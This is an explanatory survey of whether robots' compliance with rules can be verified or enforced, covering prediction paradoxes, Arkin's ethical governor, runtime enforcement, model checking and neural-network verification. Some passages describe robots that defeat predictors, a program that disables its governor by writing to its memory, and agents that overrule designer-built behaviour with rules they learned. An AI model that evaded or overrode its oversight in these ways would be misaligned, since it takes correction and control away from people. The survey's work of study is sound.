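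Scriven wrote about human behaviour, but Lewis and Richardson (2009; first published 1966) add "or indeed a suitable robot" when they summarise his argument in *Scriven on human unpredictability*. They object that Scriven makes incompatible assumptions about computation. The predictor needs enough time to work out what the system will do, including any calculation the system uses to try to repeat the prediction. The system needs enough time to repeat the predictor's whole calculation. Either could have enough time if the other's calculation were fixed, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough time at once.

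This objection applies to robots that have to reproduce the observer's reasoning. An observer with a data centre can finish a prediction that a small robot has no time or memory to repeat, which is why the 2021 theorem requires a module that can run within a robot's limits. The objection does not help an observer who announces the result, because a robot needs very little computing power to do the opposite of what was predicted.

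Such a device is easy to build. A lamp could have one button for the prediction "on" and another for "off", with a circuit that turns the lamp off when someone presses "on" and on when someone presses "off". Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers an intelligence that knows the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe but has to reveal its prediction to such a device. The intelligence should be able to predict everything, yet no prediction it reveals to the device can come true.

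One reply distinguishes between predictors inside and outside the universe they predict. An outside predictor can calculate the whole history without affecting it, but an inside predictor's prediction is a physical event that may help cause what happens next. The observers in both theorems are inside predictors, because the robot has access to the module or the verdict. An observer who keeps a verdict strictly private comes close to being outside.

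Scholars still disagree about what the paradox implies for determinism and free will. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, uses it to argue against "scientific determinism", while *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) holds that it has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. A certifier doesn't have to take a side. Nobody can correctly predict the lamp by pressing a button, but anyone who has seen the circuit can truthfully say aloud that the lamp will do the opposite of what the button predicts. Similarly, an observer can announce that the vehicle in the depot will ignore school buses if it is certified, and the announcement remains true when the vehicle receives it.

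The table compares the assumptions of the two theorems about robots that have access to the verdict.

| | Theorem 2 of 2021 | Theorem 2 of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | Both robots' programs, internal states and situations | The robot's complete program and its actions in a finite test of the observer's choice |
| What the robot sees | The program, state and situation of the robot it targets, and the module's answers to its calls | The verifier's progress and verdict |
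| Memory assumed | Bounded in terms of the robot's program and the data about its situation; a corollary covers robots with no memory limit | Enough to run the two behaviours and remember the verdict; no universal processor |
| What is ruled out | A deterministic module, usable by the robots, that always says correctly whether one robot's action towards another complies | A deterministic verifier, with a verdict the robot can read, that always says correctly whether a robot satisfies a regular, non-trivial rule |

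## Blocking unlawful actions before they happen

An observer who cannot predict what a robot will do may still be able to stop it from breaking the law. A *governor* is a component between the part of a robot that chooses actions and the motors that carry them out. It checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that breaks a rule. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines at a safe speed.

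### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design is a 2009 prototype for simulated military robots, built by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his laboratory at Georgia Tech. It restricts lethal force to what the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement allow.

Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a case that suits this design. An unmanned aircraft may attack enemy convoys inside designated zones. It finds a convoy in such a zone, but there is a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The aircraft's controller proposes an attack. The governor then goes through these steps:

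1. It turns the sensor data and the proposed action into statements, such as "the target is inside the zone" and "the target is close to a medical facility".
2. It loads the active constraints. Each is either a prohibition or an obligation, and has a logical formula. One prohibition applies if the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.
3. It evaluates the prohibitions. If any of them applies, the governor suppresses the attack.
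4. It evaluates the obligations. At least one must apply, which means that the mission's orders actually require the attack. Otherwise, the governor suppresses it.
5. It searches for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least harm to the surroundings. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less powerful weapon.

After suppressing an attack, the governor reports the constraints responsible to the planner and the operator, and the robot continues its mission. By default, the robot does not fire, since even an attack that no rule forbids needs an order requiring it. These obligations are only an extra condition on attacks the controller proposes, and the governor does not start an attack that the controller has not proposed.

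The governor checks statements about the world, which may be false. Arkin's design assumes that robots will be able to tell combatants from civilians and attach a degree of certainty to each judgement. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the target is not eligible for attack.

### A governor for the school-bus rule

A much simpler governor is enough for the delivery vehicle. If the situation is "bus" and the proposed action is "drive", the governor substitutes "wait". Otherwise, it leaves the action unchanged.

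Let R be any vehicle program, and let R′ be the same program with this governor attached. Every action in a run of R′ has passed through the governor, so the pair (bus, drive) never occurs. R′ therefore satisfies the school-bus rule, and the observer doesn't need to know whether R does. If R already satisfies the rule, R′ behaves exactly as R does.

This works for every vehicle in the impossibility proofs. The vehicle that waits for its certificate will still leave the depot and propose to drive past a bus, but the governor will make it wait. The theorems remain true because no algorithm can tell which programs R would obey the rule without the governor, but every program obeys it with the governor attached.

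The observer now has to certify the governor and its connections instead of R. Every command to the motors must pass through the governor, and R must be unable to switch it off or change it. If R could write to the governor's memory, R could run a Turing machine in the background and delete the school-bus rule when the machine halted, and the observer would face the original problem again. Arkin's design guards against tampering by requiring two-key permission for any change to the constraints that encode the laws of war.

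### The claim that observers cannot rely on a governor

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude from their second theorem that, in general, "observers cannot rely on an ethical governor", by which they mean an algorithm for verifying that the interactions of given robots are always ethical. Their formal corollary restates the theorem with "ethical" as the rule.

The corollary is therefore about P-modules, which have to predict the robot's action, whereas Arkin's governor receives an action the robot has already proposed. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann do not discuss this difference, and the following argument is not theirs.

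Suppose robot A, which does the opposite of what the module predicts, has a governor. If A proposes "go right" in the critical situation Z, the governor replaces it with "go left", which always complies in Z. A could not evade the governor by consulting a copy of it first, because the governor checks the instruction A proposes and doesn't predict which one A will choose.

Non-triviality for interactions guarantees that a suitable governor exists. "Go left" complies in Z whichever robot sends it, so a governor that replaces every proposal in Z with "go left" works for every robot fitted with it.

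More generally, the proof does not apply to a governor if an algorithm can decide from the proposed action and the current situation whether the action complies, and if the robot always has at least one action that complies.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann could reply that they meant a tool for judging any robot, including robots without a governor. The corollary is correct for such a tool, but a reader who knows Arkin's work could easily take the sentence as a claim about his design.

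They could also say that a compulsory governor changes their model, in which every valid program runs on some robot. They would have no reason to object to that change, since they recommend limiting the allowed programs as one way to make verification possible.

A more serious objection is that someone still has to establish that the robot has a working governor. If the governor is part of a large program, finding out whether it always stays active may be as hard as certifying the whole robot. The argument for governors therefore depends on keeping them separate from the program they check.

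Finally, they note that whether an action is ethical may depend on context and time. If it depends on facts the governor doesn't have, the governor can't determine whether the action is ethical by reading the proposed action alone.

### What a mechanism can enforce by stopping a robot

The theory of enforcement comes from computer security. In 2000, Fred Schneider asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program and stop it. He showed that these are all safety rules, meaning that every violation shows up in a finite log. The argument is short:

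1. The mechanism decides whether to stop the program from the log so far.
2. Once it stops a run, it has ruled out every possible continuation of that log. It therefore rejects a run exactly when some finite beginning of the run triggers a stop.
3. If it rejects all the runs that break the rule and no others, then each of those runs has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. This is a bad prefix.

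The mechanism cannot enforce every safety rule. For some, no algorithm can determine whether the next action would break the rule, so the mechanism cannot determine when to stop the program.

Schneider's result concerns programs, which do nothing further once they stop. A stopped vehicle is still on the road, and in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model its run continues forever with the output nil. Switching the vehicle off therefore does not enforce every safety rule. For example, it does not enforce the safety rule "answer every request within two cycles", because the vehicle then ignores the next request.

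Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied a more powerful mechanism, the *edit automaton*, which can also insert, drop or replace actions. A good edit automaton must always produce output that complies with the rule, and it must not change the behaviour of a program that already complies. Without the second requirement, a device could perfectly enforce the school-bus rule by keeping every vehicle in the depot.

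The table shows only whether each kind of mechanism can guarantee that the delivery vehicle complies, assuming the vehicle can carry out every inserted action.

| Rule | By switching the vehicle off | By inserting or replacing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive when a stopped school bus is ahead | Yes | Yes: replace "drive" with "wait" |
| Answer every request within two cycles | No | Yes: insert an answer before the deadline |
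| Report to the authority at least once | No | Yes: insert a report |
| Answer every request at some time | No | Yes: choose a deadline and insert an answer when it arrives |
| Give way to pedestrians from two groups alike | Only by switching it off before it meets any pedestrians | Yes, for example by making it wait for everyone |

No monitor can ever give a final verdict on the fourth rule, but a governor can guarantee that the vehicle obeys it. If the governor inserts an answer whenever a request has been open for ten cycles, every request gets an answer. However, this changes the behaviour of a vehicle that would lawfully have answered on the eleventh cycle. The governor also has to know the answer, since an empty message sent on time may not fulfil the duty.

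Edit automata can also hold actions back until it is clear that they are lawful, and then release them. This can work for messages and payments. It is of little use for driving, because turning the steering wheel two seconds late has a different effect.

In 2006, Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Schneider used computability theory to compare three ways of enforcing a rule: analysing a program before it runs, monitoring it as it runs, and rewriting it beforehand. Analysis can enforce a rule only if compliance is decidable. For monitoring, violations need only be semi-decidable, provided that the monitor can recognise each one in time to stop it. Rewriting can enforce some rules that neither of the other methods can.

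Attaching the school-bus governor to R is a form of rewriting that turns R into a compliant program. It doesn't require determining whether R was already compliant, which no algorithm can do for every R.

### When stopping is also unlawful

Suppose the delivery vehicle's front camera fails on a motorway. The governor can no longer rule out that a school bus is ahead, so it blocks "drive". The vehicle halts in a live lane, with traffic approaching at 100 km/h. Stopping there is dangerous and may be illegal. If the governor also prohibits stopping in a live lane, it has to block both "drive" and "wait", which are the vehicle's only actions.

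Arkin's governor seldom has this problem, because not firing is almost always an option. A moving car has no equally harmless default. Its designers could add another action, such as steering slowly onto the hard shoulder, but this requires a shoulder and enough working sensors to reach it. They could also rank the rules so that the governor chooses the least serious violation, much as the ETHAN program chooses between plans, but then the governor no longer guarantees that the car obeys every rule.

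A governor may also have to intervene well before a violation. Suppose the law gives a vehicle three seconds to stop after a school bus ahead switches on its lights, and the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, it needs 2.8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, but 3.6 seconds from 65 km/h. At 65 km/h, the vehicle has not yet broken the rule when the lights come on, but it can no longer avoid breaking it. The governor would have to limit the speed to 54 km/h wherever a bus might appear.

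The governor therefore has to check both that the proposed action obeys the rule now and that it leaves the vehicle a lawful way to continue, whatever happens around it. The second check requires a model of the brakes and of how other road users may behave.

### When lawfulness depends on another machine

Suppose the law forbids a vehicle to send any instruction that leads another vehicle to pass a stopped school bus. The governor can read the instruction "go ahead", but whether sending it is lawful depends on what the receiving vehicle does next. If whether that vehicle follows the instruction depends on whether a Turing machine ever halts, no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether sending the instruction is lawful.

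If the governor predicts a violation, it blocks the instruction, so the receiver cannot defeat the governor simply by doing the opposite of what was predicted. The difficulty is working out what the receiver's program would do.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) illustrates this difficulty with a railway that is installing an automatic control system for a switch, which directs trains onto one of two tracks. The engineer who wrote the software has a history of trying to harm track workers, but claims to have reformed. She gives the full source code to a robot guard, which must examine it. If some sequence of input signals would make the software send a train onto a track reserved for workers, the guard should keep her in custody. Otherwise, it should release her.

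No algorithm can make the right choice for every piece of software, even though all the relevant information is available, nothing happens by chance, and exactly one of the two choices is right.

This remains true if the engineer truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly, within c·n + c steps for an input of n bits, where c is a constant. The proof turns any program B with input y into control software for the switch:

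1. On receiving a signal of n bits, the software runs B on y for n steps.
2. If B halts within those steps, the software jumps to the harmful instruction.
3. Otherwise, it stops normally.

Some signal triggers the harmful instruction if and only if B halts on y. A guard that was always right could therefore solve the halting problem. If B were the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, a harmful signal would need at least that many bits, or about 5.9 megabytes.

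A governor on the switch would protect the workers by checking each command before the switch moves and blocking any that would send a train onto a reserved track. It would not need to analyze the software, because it checks only one command at a time. Railways have long used devices called interlockings to prevent dangerous combinations of signals and switches. The robot guard still could not determine whether to release the engineer, because that decision depends on everything her software could do.

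### Time limits and probabilities

One criticism of the example is that the robot does not have to search forever. It could stop after a day, or act on the probability that the software is harmful.

A time limit ensures that the guard decides, but not that it decides correctly. If the search has found nothing when time runs out, releasing the engineer will sometimes free a saboteur, and keeping her in custody will sometimes detain an innocent person. Englert and colleagues deliberately give the guard unlimited time, and note that a limit would only make its task harder.

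No algorithm can avoid both mistakes for every piece of software, but the guard can avoid either one alone. It can avoid ever detaining an innocent person by detaining the engineer only after it finds a harmful signal, or avoid ever releasing a saboteur by releasing her only after it finds a proof that the software is safe.

It is unclear where the probabilities in this proposal would come from. Englert and colleagues accept that the hard cases may be rare, but point out that "most programs" is hard to define when there are infinitely many. The proportion of hard cases depends heavily on how one encodes the programs. An estimate based on the past record of similar engineers and software would be more useful, but it would not show that the guard always chooses correctly.

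A lawmaker could avoid the problem by changing the rule. For example, the law could require the guard to search for one day and then release the engineer unless it has found a harmful signal. A governor can enforce this rule because compliance depends only on the clock and the result of the search. The rule requires reasonable care instead of a correct judgement about the software, so some saboteurs will go free.

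Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which drones land on suspicious vehicles, read the autopilot software and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. Englert and colleagues worry that a government could excuse a wrongful killing as a "provably unavoidable exception". Their theorem does not support this excuse, because a drone can be designed to fire only after confirming that the software is malicious. Such a drone will sometimes fail to stop an attack, but undecidability never forces it to kill people in a harmless vehicle.

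Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, describes a drone with the opposite default. The drone is about to strike enemy aircraft at a military base when civilians gather near the target. If it never finishes calculating whether to abort, it carries out the strike. Passamonti argues that the halting problem makes it impossible to build a separate "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. He concludes that machines that infer their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents.

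The halting problem rules out a checker that can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, but it doesn't show that this drone will ever fail to decide. Its designers could cut off every calculation after half a second, so that everyone would know it always finishes. The danger comes mainly from the drone's default, which is to strike unless the calculation stops it. If the drone needed fresh permission immediately before the strike, an unfinished calculation would leave the civilians unharmed.

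Passamonti would probably not count this as a moral decision, because he holds that a moral agent must be able to make a new decision in every situation. A certifier doesn't need to decide whether the drone is a moral agent, because the rule concerns only what the drone does.

### Agents that check themselves

Arkin's governor judges one proposed attack at a time. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2024) proposes checks for agents that are programs reasoning with logical rules. These checks can cover longer periods and repair what has gone wrong. She argues that checking the agents before use is not enough if they learn or if other agents can join the system at any time.

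Each of her checks can have four parts. Applied to the duty to answer requests, they might look like this:

- *Events that start the check*: a request arrives from the traffic authority.
- *A condition that must hold over some period*: the vehicle answers within two cycles.
- *Later events that may or may not affect the condition*: if the authority withdraws the request, the condition no longer matters.
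- *A countermeasure*: if the vehicle has not answered, it sends a standard reply or replaces the faulty communication software.

The designer can limit computation by choosing which conditions to check and how often, but these choices also affect what the checks can guarantee. If the vehicle checks for open requests only every ten cycles, it may detect a missed two-cycle deadline long after the violation. The countermeasure can then limit the damage, but it cannot make the run comply. To prevent the violation, the check must come early enough for the vehicle to answer before the deadline.

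Costantini notes that the agent suspends its current activities during a check. That may be acceptable for a program that schedules deliveries, but a vehicle on a motorway has to keep steering, so its checks would need a strict time limit or a separate processor.

She also wants agents to be able to overrule behaviour their designers built in if it conflicts with ethical rules the agents have learned for the present context. This could prevent harm the designers did not foresee, but it also makes certification harder, because the rules the observer examined may have changed a year later. Under Arkin's two-key arrangement, by contrast, the robot cannot change the laws of war in its memory by itself.

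Neither kind of check can correct a false description of the situation, for example if the military aircraft's sensors fail to detect the hospital. In later work, Arkin and colleagues accept that they cannot directly prove that a weapon system acts ethically. They divide this claim into smaller ones that observations can support, and propose to simulate many variants of each mission, recording what the system detects and how it reasons about an attack.

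## Restricting the robot so that compliance can be proved

An observer can check a governor because it is small and separate from the rest of the robot. A manufacturer can also make the whole robot, or the part that makes its decisions, simple enough to check. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen concede that an algorithm can decide whether a robot satisfies a rule if finite automata define both the robot's runs and the rule. Such a robot retains only its state from one cycle to the next.

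### Checking a vehicle with four states

Suppose a delivery vehicle must eventually answer every request from the traffic authority. No monitor can determine from a log whether the vehicle obeys this rule, and no algorithm can determine it for every vehicle with unlimited memory. But this vehicle has only four states. A request is open from the cycle in which it arrives until the next answer, and one answer covers all open requests.

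| State | What the vehicle does | When it enters this state |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drives | The road is clear and no request is open |
| B | Drives and answers | The road is clear and a request is open |
| C | Waits | A bus is ahead and no request is open |
| D | Waits without answering | A bus is ahead and a request is open |

The vehicle obeys the school-bus rule, because it drives only in states A and B and enters them only when the road is clear.

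To check the duty to answer, the observer uses a second automaton that looks for violations. It has two states, "watching" and "unanswered", and starts in "watching", where it can always remain. When a request arrives and the vehicle doesn't answer in the same cycle, the automaton may also switch to "unanswered". This is a guess that no answer will ever come. If an answer does come, the guess was wrong and that branch of the search ends. The check then has three steps:

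1. Pair each state of the vehicle with each state of the automaton, which gives eight pairs. Draw an arrow from one pair to another if a single cycle can lead there.
2. Find the pairs that the vehicle can reach. The only reachable pair containing "unanswered" is (D, unanswered), since the vehicle answers open requests as soon as the road is clear.
3. Look for a loop among the reachable "unanswered" pairs. There is one, because (D, unanswered) leads back to itself if the bus is still there in the next cycle.

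So the vehicle breaks the rule. If a request arrives while it is behind a bus, and the bus never leaves, it never answers.

The manufacturer can fix this by adding a fifth state, E, in which the vehicle waits and answers. If the bus is still there one cycle after the vehicle enters D, the vehicle moves to E. There are now ten pairs, and (D, unanswered) leads only to answers, so the loop is gone and the vehicle satisfies the rule.

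Looking for loops is enough because there are only finitely many pairs. A run that breaks the rule eventually stays in "unanswered" pairs forever, so it must visit one of them twice. Conversely, a vehicle that follows a reachable loop of these pairs forever breaks the rule.

The manufacturer might object that no bus stays forever. If the observer accepts this as an assumption, the search can ignore loops in which the bus never leaves, and the original vehicle also passes verification. But its certificate then doesn't cover the case where it is stuck behind an abandoned bus.

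### The cost of memory

A vehicle with n bits of memory can have up to 2ⁿ states. Twenty bits give about a million states, which a computer can search quickly. One kilobyte (8,192 bits) gives 2⁸¹⁹² states (about 10²⁴⁶⁶), far more than any computer could list.

Model checkers can often avoid listing states one by one, for example by describing large sets of them with a single formula, but this doesn't always help. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* points out that checking a finite system is *PSPACE-hard* in the worst case, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems.

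Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest that engineers aim for limits like 2⁸⁰ states instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a computer examining a billion states per second would need about 38 million years to examine 2⁸⁰ states, so even this limit is useful only if the checker can skip most of them.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also objects that finite memory lets an observer check only individual systems. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which says that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Suppose a vehicle's program runs a Turing machine in the background, ignores school buses if the machine halts, and stays parked if the memory fills up first. For any given amount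 of memory, an observer can in principle check the vehicle. But it obeys the rule with *every* amount of memory only if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can determine in general. A manufacturer who doubles the memory therefore needs a new check, but the certificate of a vehicle whose memory stays the same is unaffected.

### Leaving out details

An observer can reduce the number of states to check by using a simplified model of the robot, a technique called *abstraction*. Suppose the vehicle stores its speed and its distance from the bus as 16-bit numbers. Together they have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The model might instead record only whether the vehicle can still stop in time, which leaves two possible values.

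If every run of the real vehicle has a counterpart in the model, a proof that the model obeys the rule also holds for the vehicle. But the model may also have runs that the vehicle can't. For example, it might allow "can stop" to change to "cannot stop" at any moment, although the real vehicle always brakes early enough to prevent this. The checker would then report a violation that can't happen, and the observer would have to add detail to the model or leave the question undecided.

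A simplification that leaves out some of the vehicle's real runs is more dangerous, because one of the missing runs may contain a violation.

### Verifying the part that decides

Researchers who verify ethical robots have mostly limited their proofs to the component that makes the decisions. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) examined a "consequence engine", which predicts the outcome of each available action and keeps only the ethically best ones. Winfield and his colleagues had already tested such an engine on small wheeled robots. One robot had to reach a target while one or two other robots, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. The first robot could save them by getting in their way. It always saved a single "human", but when there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

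The model checker needed a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine and placed it in a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could reach any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because in some situations the hole was between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, it never came to believe that the human had fallen in. In the model, the first human never fell, and the second fell with probability 0.71875, because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner. A different way of choosing between equally good squares would have changed this result.

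Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unspecified actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision or the robot in a collision. The model checker explored all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted that every other action would too.

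This proof doesn't depend on the shape of the grid, but it assumes the simulation's predictions are correct. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a human will stop at the edge, the engine may choose an action that lets them fall. The engine also considers only one action at a time, so it may choose a harmless one that leaves only harmful actions for the next step.

### A later architecture and its limits

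Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) described a more complete design in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* and verified the decision-making code of a working robot. They contrast this with an earlier proof in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), which concerned a hypothetical system written in a special-purpose language.

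Their robot has a separate ethical layer between the part that proposes tasks and the part that turns tasks into movements. The layer has four modules:

- The *simulation module* predicts how each proposed task would turn out.
- The *planner module* suggests new tasks if all the proposed ones would let a human get too close to danger.
- The *ethical decision module* selects a task.
- The *ethical black box* records the data and reasoning behind each decision.

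The planner lets the layer start a rescue that the rest of the robot has not proposed, which Arkin's governor cannot do. Bremner and colleagues tested the layer with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. In one trial, a robot playing the human ordered the ethical robot to go to a dangerous object and then walked towards the same object. The ethical robot first blocked the "human's" path and then carried out the order.

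An earlier version combined all the predictions about a task into a single score. Arbitrary numbers can make a model checker's search infinite or extremely large, so the new module compares tasks directly, in the order of the laws. To check the module, the observer only needs to know whether one task is more dangerous than another or about equally dangerous, not how many metres each task leaves between a human and the danger. The table shows the computing resources the check used on an ordinary desktop computer.

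| Tasks to choose from | Assumptions about the comparisons | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None that rule out inconsistent rankings | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None that rule out inconsistent rankings | Not determined | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Rankings are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

A consistent ranking cannot be circular. If task 1 is safer than task 2, and task 2 is safer than task 3, then task 1 is safer than task 3. Without the assumption that the ranking is consistent, the checker quickly found a case in which the module never chose a task, because a circular ranking has no best option. This was a false alarm, since distances in a real room don't produce circular rankings. With the assumption, the checker took about three days to prove that the module always chooses a task.

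In the rescue trials, the module had five options: two objects to walk to and three points at which to intercept the human. Bremner and colleagues consider the check with three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three tasks. The result may well extend to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but showing this would need a separate argument.

The proof does not cover the planner or the simulation. The simulation assumes that a human walks in a straight line to some object without knowing whether it is dangerous. If the person turned round halfway, the predictions would be wrong, and the module could choose the wrong task even if its reasoning was correct. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but they claim to show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

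They also describe a way to detect when a proof no longer applies. Engineers write down their assumptions about the environment once, then use a tool to turn them into both the environment for the model checker and a monitor for the robot. If the real environment violates an assumption, the monitor reports the violation and the robot can react.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. Asimov's laws, for example, don't specify what a robot should do when it can save only one of two people in danger. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking the people affected about their values isn't enough to guarantee that such a system is correct. They consider it an open question which properties the system should have.

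### Admitting only programs that come with a proof

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen end their paper by calling for "correctness-by-construction", which means building a system in a way that guarantees it is correct. A regulator could enforce this by admitting a robot only if its manufacturer supplies a formal proof that it obeys the rule. An algorithm can always check such a proof line by line, even though no algorithm can find one for every compliant robot. A program that comes with its own proof is called *proof-carrying code*.

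Melo and colleagues propose that engineers build AI systems from a finite set of operations proven to have the desired property, combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems, none of which needs a separate proof.

Melo and colleagues also argue that AI systems should always halt, because this makes it possible to decide whether they behave as required. For a robot, halting in each cycle is not enough. The vehicle that runs a Turing machine in the background finishes every cycle on time, but its compliance is still undecidable. Melo and colleagues recognise this problem: if a program that always halts runs inside a loop, the whole system may run forever. They propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps, and suggest allowing about 2⁵ final states, few enough for experts to examine each one.

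Even if the whole system halts, its compliance may be undecidable. The railway software in the example of the robot guard always finishes quickly, but signals can be of any length, so no algorithm can determine for every such program whether some signal makes it dangerous. In Melo and colleagues' decidable example, the input has a fixed length of L bits, so an observer can in principle try all 2^L inputs. The question is decidable only if both the running time and the inputs are limited. Melo and colleagues also stress that a system that halts can still misbehave.

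Another of their suggestions is to give the system a goal that makes it want to stop. Its utility would be

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. A counter seems more reliable, because the cost only has an effect if the system really does maximise U, and the observer would have to verify this first.

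### Whether the restriction excludes useful robots

Any algorithm that lists only robots that obey a regular, non-trivial rule omits some robots that also obey it, so one might conclude that the restriction must rule out some useful behaviour.

A regulator who admits only vehicles with the school-bus governor excludes some programs but no lawful behaviour, because the governor doesn't change the behaviour of a vehicle that already obeys the school-bus rule. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, even the vehicle whose compliance depends on the conjecture would behave the same with the governor, and that version could be certified.

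If the duty is to answer every request eventually, any algorithm that lists only compliant vehicles leaves out some compliant behaviour. Suppose the list is V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. We can build a vehicle that, whenever it takes up its n-th request, computes the latest cycle in which Vₙ could answer in the same circumstances, and then answers later than that. This computation always finishes because Vₙ complies and each cycle has only finitely many possible situations. The new vehicle therefore answers every request but behaves differently from every vehicle on the list, although this extra delay seems to have little practical use.

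The practical drawback is that proofs can be long and difficult. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* notes that a system that must prove each action safe before taking it cannot take some safe actions, because their proofs are too complex. The preprint also shows that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that rewrites itself will remain safe after the next change, and it concludes that safety and generality conflict.

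That is a serious problem for an AI system that is supposed to improve itself without limit. But a delivery vehicle has a narrow task, and it can keep delivering parcels with its old software while its manufacturer submits each update for a new check. The checks would make updates slower.

### Guarantees for a limited time

An observer can also check compliance over a limited period. An algorithm can decide whether a vehicle will obey the school-bus rule for its next N cycles, even if the vehicle's memory is unlimited, by simulating every possible sequence of N situations. This works if the observer can compute what the vehicle does in those cycles and each cycle has finitely many possible situations.

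The vehicle with the five-state Turing machine ignores buses once the machine has halted, which happens in cycle 471,769 whatever the vehicle meets. At ten cycles a second, the observer could correctly certify the vehicle for twelve hours (432,000 cycles) but would have to refuse a certificate for fourteen hours (504,000 cycles).

If the program responds to its surroundings, the number of sequences quickly becomes too large to check one by one. With two possible situations per cycle, one minute of driving has 2⁶⁰⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. A practical checker therefore has to group together sequences that lead to the same state. If the robot has only n states, checking n cycles is then enough to prove that it never breaks the school-bus rule, because the shortest path to a violation never visits the same state twice. For the five-state vehicle, five cycles are enough.

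A time limit suits prohibitions better than duties without a deadline, because a request may still be open when the time runs out.

A certificate for N cycles doesn't cover cycle N + 1. The regulator could therefore require the vehicle to park when its certificate expires and stay parked until the observer has certified the next N cycles from its current state. If a separate device enforces this, the vehicle will never break the school-bus rule, since it is always either certified or parked. But its owner can't be sure that the observer will renew the certificate.

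### Controllers that are neural networks

Many robots use a neural network to recognise objects or choose actions. An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of simple calculations on each input, so it always halts. As Melo and colleagues note, an observer could in principle check it by trying every input. But even a 28 × 28 pixel greyscale image, with eight bits per pixel, can take 2⁶²⁷² forms, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

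Verification tools instead check whole ranges of inputs at once. Consider a tiny network that chooses the vehicle's speed from its distance d to a stopped school bus, where d is between 0 and 20 metres. It has two internal units:

h₁ = max(0, d − 10) and h₂ = max(0, d − 14).

The speed, in metres per second, is 2h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose the vehicle must stand still within ten metres of the bus. If d is at most 10, both units are 0 and so is the speed, which proves compliance for every distance in that range at once.

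Suppose the vehicle must also never exceed 10 m/s. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Since h₁ is between 0 and 10 and h₂ is between 0 and 6, the speed must be between −12 and 20. This doesn't prove the requirement, because the method ignores the fact that both units depend on the same distance. A slower method considers three cases:

- Up to 10 metres, the speed is 0.
- Between 10 and 14 metres, it is 2(d − 10), which is at most 8.
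- Beyond 14 metres, it is exactly 8.

The vehicle therefore never exceeds 8 m/s, and the requirement holds.

Each unit of this kind is either active or inactive, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 such units and therefore up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, but their tool could rule out most of them without checking each one. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case.

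Researchers now compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which the organisers ran all the tools on standard hardware to compare their speed and how well they cope with larger problems. The competition tests whether a tool can prove or disprove that a network meets a given formal specification, but not whether that specification expresses what the law requires.

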